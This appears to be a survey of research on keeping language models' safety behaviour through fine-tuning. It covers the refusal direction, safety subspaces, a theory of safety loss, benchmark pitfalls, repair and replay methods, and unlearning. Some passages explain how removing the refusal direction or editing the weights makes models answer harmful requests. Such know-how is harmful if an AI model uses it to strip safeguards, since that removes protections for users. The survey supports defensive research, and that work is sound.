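Freezing and projection can protect safety behaviour only if it depends on parts of the model that training on a new task can leave unchanged, and only if those parts stay in the same place during training. The evidence that safety is separate in this way is mixed. Researchers can switch off a model's refusals with little effect on its other abilities, but they have struggled to find directions in the weights that matter only for safety. A recent theory also predicts that safety erodes even when the first training steps don't affect it, but its main theorem doesn't cover training in which a developer projects every step.

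### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence that safety is separate comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in the activations that largely controls whether the model refuses. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and calculated

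r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

This gave one candidate for each layer at each template token between the instruction and the answer. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

To remove the direction, they subtracted its part from every activation, at every layer and token:

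x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then began to answer them. Adding r to the activations had the opposite effect. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. After the edit, the largest model in each of five families scored within 1.5 points of its original result on general knowledge, science questions and maths. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss. Earlier, Wei and colleagues removed a small share of the weights, which also eliminated refusals and left most other abilities intact.

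Even so, refusal doesn't depend on this direction alone. On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 70B model gave harmful answers 62.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 4.4% with its default one. The prompt must have worked through something other than the removed direction. Arditi and colleagues also don't know what the direction represents, and say it might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

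Later research has found several directions. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Wollschläger and colleagues identified cones of directions, each of which can control refusal, and another group separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Each kind has its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

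These results don't show how to keep refusals through further training. Protecting what a removal experiment finds may not be enough, as with the weights Wei and colleagues identified. The refusal direction is a feature of one finished model's activations, and fine-tuning can change both the weights that produce those activations and the weights that respond to them.

### Do the alignment directions carry only safety?

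Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety subspace in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They started from the alignment difference. For each weight matrix, they broke this difference into directions, ordered by how much each contributes, and put the top k side by side in a matrix U. Any later update ΔW then splits into two parts:

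ΔW = UUᵀΔW + (I − UUᵀ)ΔW

The first part lies along the main alignment directions, and the second is perpendicular to them. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. The harmful update did not lie along the alignment directions more than the maths update did, as it should have if those directions were specific to safety. For both updates, the share of the squared length along these directions grew in proportion to k, just as it did for random directions.

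The researchers then kept only the part of each update along the chosen directions and tested the resulting models. One control used randomly chosen directions from the same alignment difference, and the other used directions from a random matrix. The table shows results for Llama-2 7B with half of the directions kept. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Maths score after maths training | Harmfulness after training on harmful answers |
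|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 20% | 1.74 |
| Top half of the alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 25% | 2.09 |
| Half of the directions from a random matrix | 25% | 2.15 |
| All | 30% | 3.41 |

The top alignment directions made both kinds of training more effective than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect, whether good or bad.

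Safe LoRA and AsFT treat movement along the alignment difference as safe, but here, restricting a harmful update to the alignment directions left the model more harmful than restricting it to random ones. Safety may still be somewhat separate from other abilities. The top alignment directions accounted for 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21–25% for the random halves. For maths, the figures were 60% and 50%. The advantage over random directions was clearly larger for harm than for maths in three of the five models.

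The removal experiment is closer to what a developer would want to do. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. As they removed more, harmfulness and maths scores fell together. Removing alignment directions lowered maths scores more than removing random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any faster. General knowledge held steady in the two models they checked, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 3–6%, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the result. Projecting one layer at a time also failed to separate safety from learning in the ten layers they tested of the smallest Qwen model.

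### What overlap can hide

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of whole updates, in case a safety subspace existed elsewhere. In the chat models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. Safety and harmful updates might have been expected to overlap more, because they push a model's behaviour in opposite directions and so could change the same part of it. The maths and harmful updates may overlap partly because both start from the same aligned model and train it to answer questions.

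The researchers found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the refusal direction, because two groups can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 2) and (1, −2), and harmless ones produce (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Both groups span the whole plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, but the sign of the first number separates them. A linear probe or the difference between the groups' averages would reveal that separation, while a measure of subspace overlap would miss it.

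Ponkshe and colleagues reconcile the findings in a similar way. They accept that a direction can control refusals in a fixed model, but they deny that this shows there is a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning.

Their experiments don't rule out every kind of separation. They tested only linear subspaces, in fairly small models, and the alignment difference mixes safety with learning to follow instructions. To isolate safety, they also fine-tuned two base models only on answers labelled safe. But the safety-tuned Llama-2 7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version. Because this training improved safety so little, the directions taken from it are weak evidence of where safety lies. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of better and worse answers showed the same pattern.

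They also projected updates on the output side of each weight matrix, whereas null-space methods such as GuardSpace, which protected refusals without lowering task scores, work on the input side. Removing the alignment directions is therefore a poor way to protect safety, but other subspaces may still work.

### Why a safe first step may not stay safe

Even if a developer finds the right subspace, training may later drift into it. Max Springer and colleagues at Princeton University set out a theory of this drift in February 2026, in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. It begins with the loss of safety behaviour near the aligned model:

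safety loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here Δθ lists the changes to all the weights, and F is the full Fisher matrix, calculated on the safe behaviour. The formula is the same as the earlier one, but with a score for every pair of weights. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace, where a small change to the weights does a lot of damage.

A random update would almost entirely miss such a subspace. If it has 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, a random update would on average have only one seven-millionth of its squared length there. Since harmless fine-tuning does weaken refusals, something must steer it towards the sensitive directions. The theory proposes that the curvature of the new task's loss does this, under three conditions that together form the Alignment Instability Condition:

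1. Low-rank sensitivity: a small number of directions account for nearly all of F, and each of them has an eigenvalue of at least λ.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first gradient of the new task, g, has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move along the gradient, the gradient itself turns towards the sensitive subspace. In symbols, ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto that subspace, H contains the second derivatives of the new task's loss, and γ is positive.

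The proof treats training as a smooth flow down the gradient, with t as training time. Early in training,

Δθ = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive subspace. By the third, the second term does contribute, so the displacement there, weighted by sensitivity, grows at least as fast as about ½γt². Putting that into the formula for the safety loss gives

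½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply this loss by 16. The researchers suggest that this fourth-power law explains why some refusals seem to hold for a while and then fail suddenly.

A model with two weights shows how training on a new task can erode safety even when the first step doesn't affect it. Both weights start at zero, the new task's loss is −w₁ − w₁w₂, and the safety loss is 50w₂². At first, only moving w₁ lowers the new task's loss, so the first step doesn't change the safety loss. Once w₁ is positive, raising w₂ also lowers the new task's loss. After a short training time t, w₁ ≈ t and w₂ ≈ ½t², so doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the safety loss 16-fold, from about 0.00125 to 0.02.

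### The evidence for the theory

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* supports the first condition with measurements. In compressed versions of F, calculated from 100 safe answers, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. A second experiment tested whether overlap with the sensitive directions goes along with harm. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each finished update:

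overlap score = (RΔW)ᵀF(RΔW)

R is a random projection that compresses the update to 4,096 numbers. With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was low when the training data was ordinary summaries, instructions or maths, and higher when it was bad medical advice, risky financial advice or openly harmful answers. The Llama model's harmfulness rose from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 after fine-tuning on the first group, and to between 3.65 and 4.51 after fine-tuning on the second.

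Two datasets were exceptions. A set of 100 Alpaca examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, raised the Llama model's harmfulness to 3.70, but its overlap score wasn't clearly different from those of the harmless datasets. Harmless maths problems raised the Qwen model's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice.

With LoRA, the overlap score no longer tracked harmfulness clearly. The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which they have tested. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model a poor guide, or its damage may come more from curvature, which the score doesn't measure. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, so this is a serious gap in a tool meant to warn them of risk.

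The score also has two limitations with full fine-tuning. A developer can calculate it only after training the model, because it depends on the finished update. It also grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset that moves the weights further will score higher, whatever the direction.

A high overlap score could come from drift caused by curvature or from a gradient that pointed into the sensitive subspace from the start. In the second case, the safety loss grows as t², and the theory's third condition isn't needed. The researchers didn't plot safety loss against training time or measure γ, which they consider too computationally intensive to calculate, so the experiments test neither the curvature coupling nor the fourth-power law.

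### What changes when every step is projected

The paper's theorem concerns ordinary gradient flow. Its second condition requires only that the first step avoid the sensitive subspace, and nothing stops later steps from entering it. The paper nevertheless presents this result as a reason why null-space methods fail.

If a developer projects a fixed subspace out of every finished update, no step moves the weights within that subspace, so their total displacement there stays at zero however strong the curvature coupling is. In the two-weight model, w₂ never moves and the safety loss stays at zero.

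Projected training can still damage safety in other ways. Directions outside the subspace may have small eigenvalues whose effects add up over a long run. The formula for the safety loss also leaves out higher-order terms, and F can change as the weights move, making new directions sensitive. The paper points to this last problem when it calls projection a "snapshot solution" that fails "unless projections are continuously updated to track the evolving sensitive subspace". That is a reasonable concern about a fixed projection, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because projection prevents the drift that the theorem describes.

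A small change to the two-weight model shows why updating could matter. Suppose refusals depend on w₂ − ½w₁² instead of w₂ alone, so the safety loss is 50(w₂ − ½w₁²)². F is the same as before at the starting weights, so measuring it there wouldn't distinguish the two cases. The table gives the safety loss at t = 0.2, assuming very small steps.

| What refusals depend on | Ordinary training | Every step projected off the original direction | Direction recalculated at every step |
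|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ alone | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂ − ½w₁² | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the second case, w₂ must rise with w₁ to keep refusals intact. A fixed projection prevents this and does more damage than no projection. Recalculating the direction lets the two weights move together.

In the second row, all three conditions of the fourth-power law hold, yet under ordinary training the safety loss grows as t⁸, far more slowly than the law requires. The proof combines the t⁴ term with an error term that may be as large as t³, which exceeds t⁴ at small t. The theorem about drift into the original subspace still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the drift harms safety. An appendix allows the sensitive subspace to rotate, but it still assumes unprojected training, has the same error term, and requires the curvature coupling to outweigh the rotation.

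Whether real models behave more like the first row or the second depends on how far their sensitive directions move. There is some evidence that they move. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on just 10 harmful examples, its cone of refusal directions drifted steadily away from the original. Guo and colleagues saw sensitivity build up in late layers during harmless fine-tuning. But both results come from training without projection, and a projection that keeps refusals stable might also slow the movement of the directions behind them. Some methods assume the movement is small. The one in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), for example, calculates its safety subspace once from the original model and keeps it fixed throughout fine-tuning.

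### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would fine-tune copies of one aligned model on the same harmless task under four conditions: no projection, or projecting every update off a fixed safety subspace, a safety subspace recalculated at regular intervals, or a random subspace of the same size. The projection would have to cover every weight that training changes. Researchers should compare the copies at equal task scores, because a method that only slows learning would otherwise look protective. Throughout training, they would measure how far the safety subspace had rotated and how often each copy refused harmful requests that weren't used to identify that subspace.

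If the fixed projection kept refusals as well as the recalculated one, and better than the random one, safety would be separate and stable enough to protect. If refusals faded under the fixed projection but not under the recalculated one, the main problem would be that the subspace moves, as the Princeton theory suggests. If neither kept refusals better than the random one at the same task score, that would support Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety and learning are too entangled for this kind of protection.

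Parts of this experiment exist already. Sun and colleagues compared recalculated directions with fixed ones, but to protect general ability, not refusals.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a careful one, then used the main differences between the activations to define a subspace. Removing this fixed subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers on unrelated questions from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing.

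A fixed subspace can therefore keep its protective effect through a whole training run, at least in this one model. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. That failure fits the view that safety and learning are entangled, though giving bad advice may need a reckless persona in a way that solving maths problems doesn't. The projection made almost no difference when Nadaf applied it to the weight gradients instead of the activations, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it.

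## How is it checked that safety was kept, and which methods pass?

Almost every rate of harmful answers reported for these methods comes from the same kind of test. Researchers give a model a list of harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, and a judge labels each answer. Some judges are programs that only look for refusal phrases. Others are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or general language models with scoring instructions. Papers often report the share of harmful answers as an attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking the model. A separate score measures how well the model learned the new task.

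A model that refused every request that looked even slightly dangerous would pass both tests, because maths problems and film reviews don't look dangerous. Some studies therefore also measure over-refusal.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a protected model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench. If each prompt independently has a chance p of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^520. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

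(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

The model could still fail on about 0.6% of such requests, or 5,700 in a million. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same rate.

Prompts in a list often resemble one another, which weakens the result. If the 520 prompts were really 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treated all ten alike, the limit would rise to 5.6%. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, describe a Llama-3.1-8B model, fine-tuned on medical data, that refused 79.5% of HarmBench prompts and 22.1% of AdvBench prompts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because they used a trained classifier for HarmBench and only checked for an opening refusal phrase on AdvBench.

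Some tests use far fewer prompts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* examines guard models, which screen requests on behalf of other models, and finds that fine-tuning on harmless data can break them too. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after training on 2,000 Alpaca examples, while a protective penalty kept it at 75%. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so the model refused 17, 0 and 15 of them. The drop to 0 is clear, but the difference between 17 and 15 could easily be due to chance.

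None of the broken guard's answers contained harmful content either. The keyword judge classed them all as ambiguous, and the researchers describe them as off-topic and incoherent. This is a serious failure for a guard because it no longer blocks anything, but a chatbot that produced the same output would be useless rather than dangerous.

### When the model stops making sense

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real developer would choose the settings that gave the best task score. The team fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen chat models with several LoRA settings for five passes over the data, then picked the most accurate version of each. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful questions from four collections, using Llama Guard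 as the main judge.

The experiments also included Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto the alignment difference. The table compares each method's most accurate version on school maths (GSM8K) and harder science questions.

| Model and task | Harmful answers: before | Harmful answers: LoRA | Harmful answers: Safe LoRA | Accuracy: LoRA | Accuracy: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
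| Llama 1B, maths | 9.4% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama 8B, maths | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen 8B, maths | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 1B, science | 9.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 55.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 8B, science | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen 4B, science | 27.0% | 14.2% | 8.3% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
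| Qwen 8B, science | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 77.7% | 75.9% |

Ordinary LoRA never raised the harm rate by more than two points here, and it made the Qwen 4B model much safer, so Safe LoRA had little damage to prevent. Safe LoRA lowered the harm rate in six rows, raised it in two, and lowered accuracy in five. A developer could instead pick the safest Safe LoRA version, but for Llama 8B on maths that version's accuracy was 49.7%, barely above the model's 45.9% before any fine-tuning.

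The damage was small partly because of when the models were tested. Harm rates generally rose during the first one or two passes over the data and then fell. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. Accuracy was also usually highest at the end, so a developer would probably keep the final version. A researcher who stopped after one pass might test the model at its least safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

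Whether safety appears to recover can depend on the judge. After training on Alpaca, the smallest Llama model gave fewer harmful answers over time according to Llama Guard. But it complied more often according to a second judge, which checks only whether the model did what the user asked. Both results can be right, since a model can answer a harmful request without giving dangerous details. The result can also depend on the prompts. After maths training, the Llama 8B model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

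Models trained on multiple-choice science or yes-or-no questions began to answer everything with one word. When the researchers asked one for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. The Qwen 4B model's harm rate after multiple-choice training was 48.7%, and Safe LoRA appeared to cut it to 5.8%, but much of that improvement may reflect more coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring safety together with perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability.

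The study covers only LoRA, English and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it uses perplexity, a crude measure of whether an answer makes sense. But the study shows how a paper could report a large safety loss and a successful repair when the model had mostly lost the ability to write sentences.

### Comparing repairs on the same models

Most protective methods have been tested mainly by their inventors, each using their own damaged models and judges. Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a library released in September 2026, to run many methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data each, for a total of 16 combinations of model and data. Their safety score is the average refusal rate on seven collections of harmful prompts.

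Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 pairs. Maths training lowered the refusal rate by 0 to 5.6 points, while training on general instructions from Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Code training lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by only 0.3 points but Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. The subject of the training data therefore does not reliably predict how much refusals will fall. All of these models trained for a single pass, so the Canadian findings suggest that some might have recovered with longer training.

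The next table shows the best refusal rate from three kinds of repair. Task arithmetic adds a multiple of an alignment difference to the finished model's weights, which takes seconds. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning and removes the parts of each gradient that conflict with safety. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method, trains the finished model away from harmful answers.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
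|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic was enough to repair mild damage, but the slower methods did better when the damage was worse. Nine of the twelve repairs left the model refusing more often than it had before fine-tuning. That may be an improvement, or the models may have become too cautious. The average covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show which.

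Seven other methods that constrain training barely beat ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over between model families, with refusal rates of 22% or less. They include AsFT, which penalises movement away from the alignment difference, and the method that freezes a block of "safety layers". AsFT had done well in its developers' tests and reasonably well in several rivals' tests. Seth and colleagues used their own implementations and one fixed training recipe, so the methods might have done better with other settings. Zhang and colleagues also had trouble reproducing results, and left SaLoRA out of their comparison with GuardSpace because their version of it did worse than every other method.

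A model with a high refusal rate can still have lost its general ability. SCRUB, a repair with no term to protect that ability, cut accuracy on GSM8K to zero. SafeGrad raised accuracy over the damaged model by 8.9 points in maths and 10.1 points on legal questions. A repair can also reduce refusals if it is applied too strongly. In a medical model, adding the alignment difference at full strength lowered the refusal rate from 57.5% to 13.5%, while adding it at a fifth of that strength raised the rate to 72%.

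SafeTune's results are useful but not a final ranking. Each one comes from a single run with the same random seed, so small differences mean little. SafeTune's developers ran the comparison themselves, and their company licenses the library commercially. The comparison also includes no results for GuardSpace or the coupled constraints, two of the more promising null-space methods.

General tests can miss safety losses in a specific domain, as their finance example shows. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals on ordinary harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The published fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had 24 prompts.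 If so, the fall in refusals from two to none could be chance, but the rise in biased answers from 16 to 23 probably wasn't.

After two repairs, the loan model refused 97.5% of ordinary harmful prompts, more than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of its answers to the lending prompts were still biased. A developer who tested only with ordinary harmful prompts would have concluded that the repaired model was safer than the original.

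### Mixing safety examples back in

Confinement methods also need to beat the much simpler approach of mixing examples of safe behaviour into the new training data, which continual-learning researchers call rehearsal or replay. Alssum and colleagues found that replay worked well on harmless data. Their comparison also includes A-GEM, which is closely related to the projection methods. A-GEM compares the new task's gradient with the gradient on stored safety examples and removes any part that conflicts.

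After training on harmless data, models trained with A-GEM gave harmful answers 0.4% to 1.6% of the time, about as low as with replay using the old model's output scores. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, the rate was 6.8% to 16.6% with A-GEM, 1.7% to 5.9% with this kind of replay, 5.8% to 7.2% with plain mixing of safety examples, and 24.4% to 72.4% with Safe LoRA. Replay also needed very little safety data. With 5,000 training examples, the rate was 3.5% using 50 safety examples and 2.3% using 250.

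Replay's drawback was over-refusal. After training on the contaminated data, the replay models refused 9% to 16% of harmless questions that looked dangerous, while the ordinarily fine-tuned models refused about 1%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) explain the source of that drawback in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, then German summaries, then science questions, and added the same 500 safety examples to each task. They trained some models to reproduce the safe answers in those examples, some to match the original model's output scores on them, and some to do both. The table shows results averaged over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on a difficult set of harmless prompts.

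| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replaying safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the old output scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

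Matching the old outputs preserves the original model's behavior, good or bad. Mistral still complied with half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the difficult harmless prompts. Replaying safe answers teaches the model to be safer than it was, but it also taught Mistral to refuse two-thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. A mixture with more harmless examples reduced Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but led to slightly more harmful answers. Scores on the new tasks were similar throughout, so they would not have revealed these differences.

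Safe LoRA involved the same trade-off. It cut Llama's harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. It didn't help Mistral at the standard setting, though a stricter setting brought harmful answers back to about their original level in one task order. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't tune the method or measure its effect on task scores, so this isn't a fair comparison with replay.

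These results are also a reason to check a model's answers rather than its internals. Mistral's refusal direction barely changed when the model was trained to match its old outputs (a cosine similarity of 0.976) and moved much further when it was trained on replayed safe answers (0.718), yet the model trained with replay was far less harmful. In Llama, removing the refusal direction after the same kind of replay eliminated only 6% of refusals, so the model was refusing through some other mechanism.

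*SafeAnchor*, which projects updates away from safety-relevant directions, provides the best evidence that confinement can keep safety better than mixing safety examples into the training data. After three tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA and to 64.8 when safety examples made up 10% of the data. With projection alone, it fell only to 82.4. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's answers to safety prompts, plus brief replay whenever safety dropped too far, raised the final score to 85.2. These scores are averages over five random seeds, more than most of these papers report.

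However, that score averages refusals with truthfulness and social bias, and there's no reason to expect replaying refusals to preserve performance on the other two. The method's developers also ran the comparison. Still, the gap between 64.8 and 82.4 is large enough that someone else should try to reproduce it. SafeGrad has the best results so far in independent tests, though it lost 24 points in the *SafeAnchor* tests. A developer with a few hundred good safety examples should probably try replay first and check for over-refusal.

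Most confinement methods need safety examples or harmful prompts. *GR-SAP* (2026) points out that the original safety training data is often unavailable, even for models whose weights are public, so it has the model generate substitutes.

### Who has to cooperate

All of these methods change how a model is trained or edited, so they work only if the person training or editing it uses them. Alssum and colleagues assume a company that fine-tunes its own model on data its customers upload. The company controls the training procedure, so it can add replay or a projection whether or not a customer wants it. Resistance to harmful examples matters in this setting because customers control the data.

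Once a model's weights are public, nobody can control how it is fine-tuned. Anyone can download the weights and run ordinary fine-tuning, and a projection method protects safety only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it. Careless and malicious developers can both leave it out, though a careless one might be persuaded to use it. Some researchers try to build resistance into the weights before release, as TAR does, but TAR was one of the seven methods that barely beat ordinary fine-tuning in SafeTune.

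The people who use a fine-tuned model may have had no part in training it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 published derivatives of just four small open models, and warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the safety training. These organisations cannot constrain fine-tuning that has already happened, but if they have access to the weights, they can test the model and attempt a repair. However, task arithmetic and Safe LoRA both need suitable reference models to calculate an alignment difference. Seth and colleagues damaged all their test models themselves, under known conditions, and say it is an open question whether their advice on choosing a repair holds for a downloaded model with no training records.

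## How can a model be made to forget one subject and keep the rest?

Unlearning uses many of the same tools as the methods that protect refusals, but here the aim is to make the model forget. Many methods do this by minimising a loss of the form

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model's behaviour on the retain set changes or deteriorates, and α sets the weight of the retain loss.

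The measure of success depends on why the developer wants the model to forget. If a person asks a company to delete their data, the ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without it, which is usually too expensive to produce. Such a model may still get the deleted examples right. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) removed 100 random photographs from an image classifier's training data and retrained it. The new classifier classified 94% of them correctly because it had learned from similar photographs. If the subject is dangerous, the developer wants the model to be unable to help with it, even with answers it could have worked out from other data.

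### Why gradient ascent damages the whole model

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training, using gradient ascent to make the original answers in the forget set less likely. This is the same as minimising log p, where p is the probability of the original answer. Log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum and training never converges.

Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the answer becomes less likely. A language model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. For a one-token answer with probability p, gradient ascent pushes the answer's score down with a strength of 1 − p. The push is weak while the model is confident of the answer and close to its maximum once the model has stopped giving it. In ordinary training, the push weakens as the model learns the answer.

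Other subjects depend on the same weights as the one being removed, so training updates that don't shrink as the model forgets keep disturbing those weights after the forgetting is complete. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the two subjects fell to 25% and 24%, which is what guessing gives. Its accuracy on MMLU, with a focus on related subjects, also fell, from 61% to 24%. Adding a retain loss raised the final MMLU score only to 27%.

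Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. It comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, a different team from the one behind GuardSpace. They started from a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones. The resulting loss is

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the answer. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

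2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

which is 1 at the start and approaches zero as p does. The table gives the push on the score of a one-token answer that the original model gave with probability 0.9.

| Current probability of the answer | Gradient ascent | NPO with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

A smaller β delays the fading. With β = 0.1, the push is still 0.77 at a probability of 0.01, and NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier whose forget examples barely overlap, the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

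Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, try to make it forget some of them, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those authors. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, though a high p-value doesn't prove that the models are the same.

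When the researchers used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. A developer would have to stop at the right moment, which varied from case to case with no clear pattern. With ten authors to remove, only versions of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. With 20, only NPO combined with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's other abilities. After the researchers adjusted the weight on the retain loss, this combination could remove even 180 of the 200 authors.

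A moderate retain loss also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Models trained by gradient ascent often produced gibberish, and models trained to say "I don't know" sometimes gave that answer to common-sense questions.

NPO limits how strongly training changes the model, but it doesn't direct those changes away from knowledge the model should keep. When Wang and colleagues tried it on Zephyr-7B, accuracy on dangerous biology questions fell from 64% to 48%, and the MMLU score fell slightly more, from 61% to 44%.

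### Scrambling the activations

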